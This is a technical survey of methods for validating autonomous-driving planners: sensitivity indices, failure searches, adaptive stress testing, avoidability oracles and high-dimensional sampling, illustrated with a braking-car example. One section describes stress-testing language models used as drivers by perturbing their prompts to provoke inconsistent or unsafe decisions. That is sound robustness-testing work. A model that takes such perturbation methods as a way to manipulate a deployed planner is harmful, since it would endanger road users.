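In regional sensitivity analysis, the tester runs the system on random inputs, separates the failing runs from the passing ones, and compares how each input is distributed in the two groups. A common measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which lies between 0 and 1. In the braking car's passing runs, the sensor error averages close to zero with a standard deviation of 1 m. In its failing runs, it averages about 2.7 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The largest gap is about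 0.88 for both the sensor error and the delay, so the distributions of both inputs differ clearly between the two groups, even though their first-order indices for failure are tiny.

This comparison leaves out how the inputs vary together. Among the braking car's failures, a larger sensor error usually comes with a smaller delay, which can't be seen from either distribution alone. Principal component analysis, which Warner and colleagues applied to failing runs of their truck planner, can detect such patterns.

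Testers can also use kernel-based dependence measures, which check whether runs with similar values of an input tend to have similar outcomes. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. With a suitable kernel, the measure is zero only if the input and the outcome are statistically independent. Testers can use the same random sample of runs for every input, so the number of runs need not grow with the number of inputs, d, as it does in the Saltelli scheme.

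*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) adapts these measures to failures by giving each run a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its output. The weight can rise gradually around the failure threshold so that near misses count in part, which helps when failures are rare. The braking car stops with less than 2 m to spare in about 1.7% of runs, more than eighty times as often as it collides. In repeated samples of 1,000 runs, the dependence measures were much more precise than the correlation ratio, also called the first-order Sobol index. However, the dependence measures are not shares of a total, so a value twice as large does not mean twice the influence.

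Regional analysis and kernel measures can miss failures caused by combinations of inputs if the tester applies them to one input at a time. Suppose a planner failed exactly when its two position sensors erred in opposite directions. Each sensor would err to the left in half of the failing runs and half of the passing runs, so neither method would detect an effect. Both first-order indices would be zero, but both total indices would be 1.

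### Correlated inputs

So far the inputs have been independent, but in real use heavy rain may degrade the range sensor and the brakes at the same time. If the braking car's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the failure probability rises from 2 to about 19 in 10,000.

The Sobol indices also can no longer be read as shares of the variance. A large sensor error now tends to come with a long delay, so the average margin falls by 1.5 m for each metre of sensor error. The first-order index of each input becomes 1.5²/3 = 0.75, and the two add up to 150% of the variance. The total index of each is 0.25, which is smaller than the first-order index. This cannot happen with independent inputs.

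Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, review several remedies. The simplest is to treat correlated inputs as one group, which gives no information about the members. Their own proposal uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Let val(A) be the share of the output's variance that a set A of inputs accounts for. The Shapley effect of an input is the average increase in val when that input joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. For two inputs this is

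Sh₁ = ½ [val({1}) + 1 − val({2})].

With the correlated errors above, each Shapley effect for the margin is ½ (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. Il Idrissi and colleagues compute them for the yes/no outcome of whether a failure occurs, so that the effects measure each input's contribution to failure rather than to ordinary variation.

Shapley effects do not separate an input's own effect from its interactions with other inputs. In the original braking-car example, where the inputs are independent, the Shapley effects for failure are also 0.5 and 0.5, even though almost all of that comes from the interaction. An input can also receive credit because it is correlated with another input that matters. If the margin depended only on the sensor error, a delay with a correlation of 0.5 to that error would still receive a Shapley effect of 0.125, although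 fixing the delay would not change the margin.

Finding enough failures to estimate Shapley effects can take many simulation runs. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, estimate the effects from the runs of an existing importance-sampling study. Those runs already contain many failures, so the estimates need no further simulation.

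### Dropping inputs before a costlier search

After finding that some inputs are unimportant, a tester can fix them at typical values and vary only the rest in a more compute-intensive search. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives the usual criterion that an input with a small total index can safely take any reasonable constant value. This criterion applies to the output whose variance the tester measured, and an input that meets it may still affect failures, as the icy road example shows.

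Cheaper screening has a more basic weakness, which Werling and colleagues demonstrate with invented data. Their output is the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane. The candidate factors are the intruder's offset (x₁), its orientation (x₂), the car's own speed (x₃) and rain (x₄), each set to −1 for low or +1 for high. The data come from the formula

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

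A one-at-a-time design keeps the other factors low while it changes orientation (x₂). When speed (x₃) is low, the terms −2x₂ and −2x₂x₃ cancel, so 100 runs show no significant effect of orientation. At high speed, the same change would lower y by 8. A factorial design, which runs all 16 combinations of the four factors six times each, detects the effect with 96 runs and gives confidence intervals about a third narrower. A Morris screen would probably have detected it too, because it would miss the effect only if all five of its paths changed orientation at low speed, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

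Morris screening is much less reliable when the output is a rare failure. Suppose the tester screens the braking car with five paths on a four-level grid from −3 to +3 standard deviations and records only whether it collided. The car collides at only one of the 16 grid points, where both errors are at +3. The chance that no path reaches this point is 35%, and the chance that at least one path reaches it but only one of the two errors shows an effect is 32%. In the second case, the tester would fix the other error at zero and estimate a failure probability of 3 in ten million, about 700 times too low. If she had recorded the margin instead, a single path of three runs would have shown both effects.

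Testing sensors one at a time can also understate a factor's effect on a redundant system. Werling and colleagues advise testers to keep a weak factor if it acts on several sensors at once. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect an obstacle, and each sensor independently misses one obstacle in 1,000. The car then fails to brake for about three obstacles in a million. If fog, present 1% of the time, raises each sensor's miss rate to 5%, each sensor's overall miss rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.15%, a change that testers looking at single sensors might well dismiss. But the car now fails to brake for about 75 obstacles in a million.

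When in doubt, Werling and colleagues keep the factor or run more experiments. A tester can also check a reduced search by rerunning its near misses while varying the dropped inputs. This takes few runs, and a dropped input is most likely to change the outcome in a near miss.

### Applications to vehicles and learned planners

Few studies appear to compute Morris or Sobol indices for the safety margin of a learned planner, even in 2025 and 2026. Most sensitivity studies of learned driving models still change one input at a time.

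*Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh et al., 2024) studied Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, two networks that forecast where other road users will go. It perturbed each type of input by half of its range in the data (40 m for a position, 15 m/s for a velocity) and measured the percentage increase in the forecast's average distance from the true path. Perturbing the record of past movements had by far the largest effect. For Trajectron++, the median effect was about 200 times that of perturbing the map image.

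Nearly all of this came from the most recent position and velocity. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to the design of the two systems: both start the forecast from the current state, so an error there shifts the whole path. When they left Trajectron++'s starting point intact, the map image (a median increase of 85.5%) mattered about as much as the movement record (83.4%). The original ranking therefore reflects how the forecast is assembled more than what the network learned.

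They next fed perturbed forecasts to a simple optimisation-based planner, in one recorded scene where an automated car follows another vehicle. Perturbing the map image raised the forecast error from 1.97 m to 26.52 m, and the planner planned an abrupt stop from about 17.6 m/s. Setting the other vehicle's latest velocity to zero had the same effect. This shows how an error in a learned forecast can reach the plan, but the evidence is thin because it comes from planned paths in one scene, with no closed-loop simulation of what would follow. The image perturbation also had a size of 20, whereas the one the paper describes as undetectable had a size of 0.025, apparently on the same scale.

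Low sensitivity can also be a safety problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed a pedestrian from the input of six learned driving policies and compared the plans with and without it. In situations that called for a reaction, having the pedestrian in the input improved safety by at most 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Replacing the plan with the human driver's actual path improved it by 0.57. At the recorded speed, removing the pedestrian changed the rate of collisions with the pedestrian's recorded path by at most 0.4 percentage points for every policy. How far each policy planned to drive did explain the collisions, and that distance ranged from half to more than twice the human driver's. A tester looking for harmful perturbations would have ranked "pedestrian missing from the input" near the bottom, because the plans hardly depended on the pedestrian.

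*GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) computed Sobol indices for complete vehicle systems with learned components. One of its five test cases was a vehicle that drives between rows of crops and steers using a neural network that processes camera images. Capturing and processing the images took over 99% of the simulation time. A Monte Carlo study of 1,000 runs with 100 time steps each took 19.5 hours. The indices needed about a million samples to settle, and at that rate a million single time steps would take about eight days.

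GAS avoids most of this computation in two stages. It first records the network's errors on 350 images at each of 121 combinations of heading and position, and fits a formula for the distribution of those errors. It then approximates the whole vehicle, including its steering and motion, by a fourth-degree polynomial. For the crop vehicle, this polynomial has 70 terms, 53 of which are interactions. The indices computed from the polynomial differed from the reference values by 0.0004 on average and by 0.06 at most.

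Those reference values came from the model with the fitted error formula, not from the original simulator, which has different inputs. The formula includes the effects of lighting, crop type and crop age in one random error, so the indices cannot show which of them matters. The indices also measure how the vehicle's state at one time step depends on its state a tenth of a second earlier, not how any input affects failure. The speedup for this analysis was only a factor of 1.4, because the model with the fitted formula already ran quickly.

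Werling and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to reach a design decision in a worked example, where a car meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of at least a moderately severe injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly ten times the total permitted risk. Scatter plots of the simulated runs showed that the risk depended mainly on the car's initial speed and that more accurate control would hardly reduce it.

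The obvious remedies were to lower the maximum speed, which would have made the system unavailable too often, or to remove a delay in the sensor processing, which would have caused false braking. Fleet data then showed that vehicles intruded into the lane because the neighbouring lane was congested. The engineers therefore limited the difference in speed between the car and the neighbouring lane, and used a local sensitivity analysis to choose a limit that met the risk target without making the system unavailable. Gradients suit this last step because the engineers set the limit themselves and it has no uncertainty of its own.

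BMW applied the framework to a real product, but Werling and colleagues chose the numbers in their example for clarity, so those numbers are not evidence of how safe the product is. The speed limit they arrived at is separate from any trained network, and engineers could impose a similar one on a learned planner without retraining it. They would then have to repeat the analysis, because a slower car encounters different situations and its planner may respond differently.

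## Searching for failures

In a search, the results so far determine the next run, whereas in a controlled experiment or a sensitivity analysis the tester chooses most of the runs in advance. More of the runs in a search therefore test conditions close to a violation. The simplest goal is falsification, which means finding any run with a negative margin.

### Minimising the margin

A tester can treat falsification as an optimisation problem by searching for the smallest margin and stopping at the first negative value. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier tools that do this with general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing. According to the paper, falsification can handle much larger systems than formal verification but generally cannot prove that failures are absent.

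Bayesian optimisation suits simulators in which every run is expensive:

1. Run the simulator at a few widely spaced perturbations and record the margins.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. For every untested x it gives a predicted margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from the tested points.
3. Run the simulator at the x with the lowest value of μ(x) − κσ(x), where the constant κ sets how much uncertainty counts.
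4. Add the result, refit the model and repeat until a margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 1 m with an uncertainty of 0.2 m at one point, and 2.5 m with an uncertainty of 1.5 m at another. With κ = 2, the scores (margin minus κ times uncertainty) are 0.6 and −0.5. The search tests the second point next because its greater uncertainty gives it the lower score, even though its predicted margin is larger. The method works less well for a planner that switches abruptly between braking and swerving, because a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar perturbations give similar margins.

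The cross-entropy method takes more runs but makes no such assumption. The tester draws a batch of perturbations from a probability distribution, keeps the tenth with the lowest margins, fits a new distribution to those, and draws the next batch from it. For the braking car, whose margin is m = 5 − e − 20t, the first batch comes from the disturbance model, in which the sensor error e and the brake delay t both average zero. With batches of 1,000 runs and independent normal distributions, the method proceeds roughly as follows:

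| Batch | Average sensor error | Average brake delay | Share of runs that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0 s | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 0.06 s | 1% |
| 3 | 2.2 m | 0.11 s | 23% |

The first batch will probably contain no collision, but its near misses are enough to move the second batch in the right direction.

If either method keeps searching after the first collision, it moves towards increasingly extreme perturbations. If the tester allows errors of up to six standard deviations, the smallest margin is −7 m, which occurs when both errors are at their limits. Under the disturbance model, the density at this point is about 10¹³ times lower than at the most likely collision, so the car will almost certainly never have this crash, the worst in the simulator.

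### The most likely failure

Lee and colleagues argue that in many domains a thorough enough search can nearly always find a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any planner to avoid it. They therefore look for the most likely failure.

For the braking car, this failure combines a sensor error of 2.5 m with a brake delay of 0.125 s, and a short calculation shows why. Let u be the sensor error and v the brake delay, both in standard deviations, so that e = u metres and t = 0.05v seconds. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus ½(u² + v²), and the car reaches the obstacle when u + v = 5. The most likely failure is therefore the point on this line with the smallest u² + v². Since

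u² + v² = ½[(u + v)² + (u − v)²] = ½[25 + (u − v)²],

the smallest value occurs when u = v = 2.5.

Without the formula, a tester could apply the same optimisers to a different objective, which scores each failing run by its log-density and gives every passing run a worse score than any failing run. This works for two inputs, but in a real test the perturbation is usually a long sequence, and the effect of each value depends on the values before it.

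### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues present adaptive stress testing (AST), which treats the choice of the whole sequence of perturbations as a decision process. The learning agent is the tester's search algorithm, or solver, and the planner under test is part of the environment. At each time step, the solver chooses a perturbation, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration. The simulator then advances one step and returns how probable that perturbation was and whether the planner has failed. The solver needs no access to the planner's internals.

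Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, set out the reward compactly:

- zero on reaching a failure,
- minus infinity if the run ends without one,
- and at every other step the log-probability of the perturbation chosen.

The printed formula has an extra minus sign before the logarithm, but the explanation makes the intended formula clear. Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely one that ends in failure.

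A variant of the braking car shows how these reductions in log-density add up. Suppose the sensor takes a new reading every 0.05 s, during which the car covers 1 m, and each reading has an independent error. The planner brakes at the first reading of 30 m or less. To delay braking, the solver must add any positive error at a true gap of 30 m, more than 1 m at 29 m, and more than 2 m at 28 m. If it adds nothing at 27 m, the car brakes there with 2 m to spare, and a brake delay of 0.1 s (two standard deviations) uses up that margin. This sequence has a log-density ½(0² + 1² + 2² + 2²) = 4.5 below that of a run with no errors. Two false readings and a longer delay lower the log-density by 5, and four false readings with a shorter delay lower it by 7.5, so the failure with three false readings is the most likely.

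Two kinds of solver are common. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are the perturbations tried so far:

1. Starting at the root, follow at each node the perturbation a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q is the average total reward after choosing a in state s, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits, and c is a constant. The second term is large for perturbations that the search has seldom tried.
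2. Occasionally add a new perturbation to a node. With a continuous range of values, the search adds them slowly, so that it revisits old ones often enough to estimate their worth.
3. Complete the run with random perturbations.
4. Use the total reward to update Q for every perturbation along the path.

If the search cannot access the simulator's state, it can store the list of random seeds that led to a node and replay them to return to that node.

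The alternative is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to generate the perturbations. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the network receives the state of the simulation and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The solver draws the next perturbation from this distribution. Training makes perturbations more probable if they led to a higher total reward.

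### From aircraft to cars

AST began in aviation. Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. They searched simulated encounters of two and three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the developers. They also ran a differential version, which simulates two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only the new one fails.

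Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. Two solvers, tree search and reinforcement learning, controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of their position and speed. Both found collisions, mainly because the car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. Reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulation steps. Much of the difference arose because tree search left small amounts of unnecessary noise at some steps, which added up over a long run. The car followed a hand-written driving rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, so the result shows that the search works but does not show how learned planners fail.

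Koren and Kochenderfer explain a practical weakness of the log-probability reward. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely perturbations, but the reward at each step is highest for likely ones. In the variant above, adding no error to a reading always earns the highest immediate reward, and the only signal that this was wrong is the penalty at the end of the run. Koren and colleagues had therefore reduced that penalty when the pedestrian ended up closer to the car, much as a margin would.

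Koren and Kochenderfer removed this hint and used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on video games where rewards are rare. It keeps a pool of partial runs, picks a promising one, replays its perturbations to return to the same point and explores from there. It found collisions in harder crosswalk scenarios where the two older solvers found none. A second phase trains a network starting from the last step of a known failure and gradually moves the starting point back. This phase found a more likely version of every failure it was applied to, including those from the older solvers, so the "most likely failure" reported in an AST study may not be the most likely one that exists.

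Both crosswalk studies also replace the log-probability with a function of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between a perturbation and its expected value, generalised to several dimensions. This can change which failure the solver selects, because the log-density of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a solver chose the original braking car's two errors at separate steps. The distances would sum to 5 however the five standard deviations were divided between the errors, so a plain sum would not distinguish the most likely failure from the others. The formula of Koren and colleagues, −log(1 + distance), is worse here. It gives a total penalty of 1.8 when the sensor has all the error and 2.5 when the split is even, so it ranks the sensor-only failure higher even though its density is about 500 times lower. Squaring the distance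 would avoid the problem.

### Crashes that no planner could avoid

A common objection to these searches is that many of the crashes they find reveal nothing about the planner. For example, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran AST on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

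One remedy from Corso and colleagues is to change the reward so that a collision counts as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set fraction of the run. These rules define a minimum safe distance based on the speeds, reaction time and braking power of those involved, and specify how to respond when the distance is too short. If a car reacts instantly to a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is its stopping distance.

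With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions with a single pedestrian. With the new reward, it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them it had done so for over a quarter of the run. The car was at fault in every collision by definition, but the search did show that such collisions existed. In one, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian in front of it. The result depends on the braking and acceleration limits that the tester assumes. It also depends on treating fault as a substitute for avoidability, although a car that obeys every rule may still have had room to swerve.

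A solvability check tests more directly whether a collision is avoidable, by looking for a safe response to the same attack. Zeng and colleagues turn a neighbouring vehicle into a threat and hold its path fixed. The tested car must keep to its original course until 0.6 s after the attack becomes observable. It may then brake in its lane at up to 8 m/s² or follow a response the generator has computed. If either prevents the collision, the scenario counts as avoidable. STRIVE, an earlier generator, also keeps only scenarios for which it can find a safe response.

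Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, require more room to escape. They keep an attack only if they can find an escape path that clears the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay, and they rejected 15% of their attacks for failing this test.

Failing to find a safe response does not prove that none existed, so some of the rejected 15% may have had an escape with 3 m of clearance. Seyam and colleagues also fix the attacker's whole future path before computing the escape, and no planner knows that path in advance. Zeng and colleagues' braking test is more convincing in this respect, because a planner can decide to brake hard without knowing what the other driver will do next.

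Perturbed sensors raise the same problem, since the check uses true positions and the planner receives false ones. In the most likely failure of the braking car, the planner could not have detected that its reading was 2.5 m too long. It could still have prevented the collision by braking at a perceived gap of 35 m, so its learned threshold was at fault. To attribute a failure to the planner, a tester must therefore show that a better rule existed for the same observations.

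### Test oracles for learned policies

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a test outcome is correct. The margin is an oracle for the safety constraint, but not for whether the planner was at fault. A learned policy has no specification that lists the right action in each state, so the tester must judge fault indirectly.

One way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to run a second planner from the same state. The second planner can be slow and have access to information the first one lacks, though this brings back the problem of hindsight. If it stays safe, the failure was avoidable. If it also fails, the question remains open. Differential AST similarly looks for encounters that the older system survives.

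A relaxation oracle needs no second planner. The tester makes a situation easier in a way that cannot remove a safe response. For example, she keeps the gap to an obstacle the same and lowers the car's initial speed from 20 to 15 m/s. If the car stops safely from 20 m/s but collides from 15 m/s, the planner is at fault, because braking at the same point would have stopped the slower car sooner.

Metamorphic testing checks whether the outcomes of related tests have the expected relation to each other. The relaxation oracle is one form. In another, the tester changes something that should not matter, such as the order of facts in a prompt, and checks whether the planner still chooses the same action. A changed action is weaker evidence of failure than a collision, because both actions, such as braking and changing lanes, may be safe.

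### A language model as the driver

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) used AST to find inconsistent decisions by language models driving a simulated car on a highway. The model reads a description of nearby traffic and chooses whether to change lane to the left, change lane to the right, accelerate, decelerate, or carry on. The study used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so its numbers may not apply to much larger ones.

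The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the prompt. It has nine perturbation actions:

- set a conservative or an aggressive driving style (two actions),
- remove position, speed, acceleration or lane information (four actions),
- remove the worked examples,
- add sensor noise,
- shuffle the order of the details.

Each prompt uses one style and keeps at least one type of information, which gives 2 × 15 × 8 = 240 settings. Asking for five answers under every setting at 20 moments would take 24,000 model calls, so Chakraborty and colleagues compared near-complete trees with tree searches limited to about 60 settings. They set the reward to the increase in how "undesirable" the five answers were, measured either by how much the answers differed or by how badly the chosen actions scored in the simulator, where a collision carries a penalty.

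In the near-complete trees, Llama 3.2 gave at least three different actions in five answers under about 60% of the settings, Dolphin 3.0 under about 52%, and Qwen 3 under 24%. Some of this variation may be random, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In earlier trials with hand-picked perturbations, shuffling the details greatly affected how often the models changed their decision, with or without sensor noise. This matters more to a safety tester than the effect of a missing sensor, because shuffling removes no information.

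The limited searches found inconsistent settings at almost the same rates as the complete tree: 60% to 64% for Llama, 49% to 54% for Dolphin and 18% to 27% for Qwen. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial tree describes a model about as well as a complete one. But a search that concentrated on inconsistent settings should have found them at a clearly higher rate than the complete tree. Picking 60 settings at random would probably have found them at about the same rate as the limited searches.

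Crashes were harder to produce. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted Qwen with the settings that had the worst simulator scores over ten closed-loop episodes. Some of the prompts led to collisions, but not reliably, which they attribute to having built the trees on only 20 moments. The reward also has no likelihood term, so the solver's penalty for removing all speed information is no greater than for removing the lane number. They suggest adding a penalty for removing sensors that seldom fail. Without it, the search finds settings that disrupt the model, but not the most likely ones.

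### Tests of learned driving planners

Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, which read the positions of nearby vehicles and output a path. They ran both planners in closed loop on 100 avoidable generated scenarios from each of two collections of traffic scenes, nuScenes and CommonRoad, and on each scenario's seed, the scene before the edit. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area. The table gives failure rates in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Differences are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded values.

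| Planner and scenes | Generated scenario | Unperturbed seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, nuScenes | 6 (2–10) | 0 (0–1) | 5 (2–10) |
| Flow Planner, nuScenes | 17 (11–24) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (9–21) |
| Diffusion Planner, CommonRoad | 13 (8–20) | 3 (0–7) | 10 (3–18) |
| Flow Planner, CommonRoad | 18 (8–28) | 4 (1–8) | 15 (5–25) |

The edit very probably caused the added failures, because almost all of them were collisions with the attacking vehicle, and none of the failures on the seeds involved it. The failure rates on the CommonRoad seeds are low partly because those seeds are Diffusion Planner's own plans, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the scenes in which the plan was safe.

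The generator designs each attack against a car that does not react, rather than searching against either planner. Both planners therefore face the same scenarios, so it is fair to compare their failure rates on nuScenes, where Flow Planner's is higher. A search aimed at one planner would probably find more failures.

The failure rates also depend on how severe an attack the tester requests. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on nuScenes, this time requiring that the attacker brake to a standstill and that the tested car need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. On 64 scenes with a braking lead vehicle, the failure rate rose from 13% to 42% for Flow Planner but only from 8% to 11% for Diffusion Planner. On 62 scenes in which a vehicle cut in, it rose from 9% to 58% for Flow Planner and from 2% to 15% for Diffusion Planner. Both planners look tolerable under mild attacks, but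 Flow Planner deteriorates much faster as the attacks become more severe.

Seyam and colleagues studied DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, which plan from camera images. Before searching for failures, they examined the planners' collisions on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that uses photorealistic images and puts another vehicle on a collision course. In 95.9% of the episodes in which DiffusionDrive collided, it had detected the other vehicle. They concluded that the weak point was planning rather than perception.

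That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly further than the figure supports. DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93% of all episodes, including the safe ones, so a high share among the collisions is not surprising. "Detected" means that it found the vehicle in at least half of the possible instances between 5 and 35 m. Raising this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the share from 97.8% to 89.3%, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold. But recall does not measure whether the planner had the other vehicle's speed and heading right, and an error in either could look like a planning failure. The evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that DiffusionDrive collides because it fails to detect the other vehicle.

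Seyam and colleagues estimate that rendering video for every candidate attack would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, so they searched with a fast surrogate for each planner instead. To build it, they copied the part of the network that plans the path and trained a small adapter to feed it the true positions of road users instead of images. They could then compute how the planned path changes with the attacker's steering and acceleration, and adjust these by gradient descent until the two vehicles collided. The search took about 30 GPU-hours for each planner.

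They then rendered 50 attacks for each planner as video and ran the original networks on them. SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26. About half of the attacks on DiffusionDrive therefore worked only on the surrogate, so a tester should count a failure only after reproducing it on the real planner. The surrogate also misses failures, and on ordinary driving data it predicted only 54% of the collisions in DiffusionDrive's own plans.

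Failures found on one planner transfer only partly to another. DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after further training on the 50 scenes found by attacking it, each with an escape path as the correct answer. Training it on the scenes found against SparseDrive lowered the rate only to 30.8%. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. Retraining also changes a planner, so an engineer who has fixed the known failures should run a new search as well as repeat the old tests.

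### Finding the same failure repeatedly

A search that maximises a single reward tends to return variants of one failure. In the version of the braking-car example with repeated readings, a solver would return the failure with three false readings, which has a penalty of 4.5, and might never report the one with two, which has a penalty of 5. The simplest remedy is to fix the first failure and search again, but this means retraining the learned planner, which is slow and may introduce new failures.

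Corso and colleagues instead added a reward bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. The solver measures this difference by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distance between corresponding segments. In the crosswalk test with two cars, the search with the ordinary reward had found 25 collisions caused by pedestrians. With the new reward, it found 15 such collisions, four in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. The last ten are the failures an engineer could act on, and the ordinary search had missed all of them in the same number of iterations.

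Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid has five ranges for the angle of approach and five for the difference between the two vehicles' arrival times at the point of contact. A very effective cut-in can therefore displace only other attacks in its own cell. The tester must still choose the grid's axes, and failures that differ only in some other way, such as lighting, fall in the same cell.

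Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, apply a similar idea to robots. They test vision-language-action models on picking up one of seven objects, such as a can, a carrot or a sponge, in different positions and orientations. The first scenes are as different from one another as possible. Once the results include both a success and a failure, the algorithm trains a random forest to predict failure from the scene, and gives each new candidate the score

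α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from the nearest tested scene, scaled to lie between 0 and 1).

The weight α starts near zero and rises with the share of the budget used, up to 0.85, so early tests spread out and later ones concentrate on scenes likely to cause failures. The algorithm retrains the forest after every run. A second algorithm sorts candidates by distance and runs the first one that its model predicts will cause a failure.

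In tests of four models, FATE-VLA found more failures, and more varied ones, than random or purely diversity-driven testing. The success rate of GR00T-N1.6 was 64.4% under a baseline method and 34.7% under FATE-VLA. A failure here means the robot did not lift the object, which is not necessarily dangerous. The algorithms also do not check whether another policy could have lifted it, so some failures may come from positions that are awkward for any controller.

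### When a search finds nothing

GR00T-N1.6's success rate was lower with the second method only because that method chose harder scenes, so neither figure gives the probability of failure in use. The same is true of any failure rate from a search, because the algorithm chooses inputs based on their results rather than drawing them from the disturbance model.

A directed search that finds no failure does not put a bound on the failure probability, even though it may be much more thorough than random testing. If 2,000 independent random runs all pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.15%. To get a similar bound from a directed search, she would need to know how likely the algorithm was to find a failure region of a given size, and that depends on the region's unknown shape.

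In the earlier example, the braking car meets an icy road in one run in 10,000. Suppose the simulator treats ice as either fully present or absent, so that the margins on dry roads give no indication of the danger on icy ones. A cross-entropy search that starts from the disturbance model will probably draw no icy roads in its first batch of 1,000, and it will stop drawing them as it refits its distribution to the runs with the lowest margins. If the planner were safe on dry roads, the search would end without finding a failure, even though the car would crash on nearly every icy road.

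When a search finds no failures, a tester can plant a known fault to check whether the search would detect it. For example, she could lower the planner's braking threshold from 30 m to 27 m and run the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the resulting collisions, its earlier result is weak evidence that the planner is safe. If it finds them, she knows it can detect that kind of fault, but she still can't estimate how likely it is to detect faults she didn't think to plant.

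## Methods for inputs with many dimensions

The braking car has two uncertain inputs, so a tester could try ten values of each in 100 runs. With d inputs, the same grid takes 10^d runs. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) gives the same count, 10^d, for sampling one point per unit of volume when each input ranges from −5 to 5. Random simulation in the truck study by Warner and colleagues took about 47 seconds per run, so a grid over six inputs would take about a year and a half at that speed.

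Sensor noise adds far more than six inputs. A planner that receives two noisy readings at each of 100 time steps has 200 inputs, and a grid with ten values per input would take 10^200 runs. Screening out unimportant inputs helps little, because each reading has only a small effect.

The precision of Monte Carlo simulation depends only on the failure probability and the number of runs, not on the number of inputs. However, it requires many runs when failures are rare. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* needed 707 million random runs to collect 1,028 collisions in one of its four intersection scenarios. A directed search can find failures in far fewer runs, but it must learn where they are, and this gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

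### Why the most likely failure can be unlike the others

Suppose the 200 noise values are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner breaks the safety constraint when their average exceeds 0.25. The failure probability is about 2 in 10,000, the same as for the braking car. The most likely failure has all 200 values at 0.25.

Random simulation would almost never produce such a run. In a typical failing run, the values have a mean of about 0.27 and a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly 40% of them are negative.

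The squared distance of a run from the origin is the sum of its d squared input values, each of which averages 1, so the distance is usually close to √d. *SunBURST* (2026) gives the spread around that distance as about 0.7, however large d is. With 200 inputs, nearly every run lies in a thin shell between 12 and 16 standard deviations from the origin. Typical failures are also in this shell, at about 14.6, while the most likely failure is at 3.5. The probability density at the most likely failure is more than 10^43 times as high as at a typical one, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no runs fall in it.

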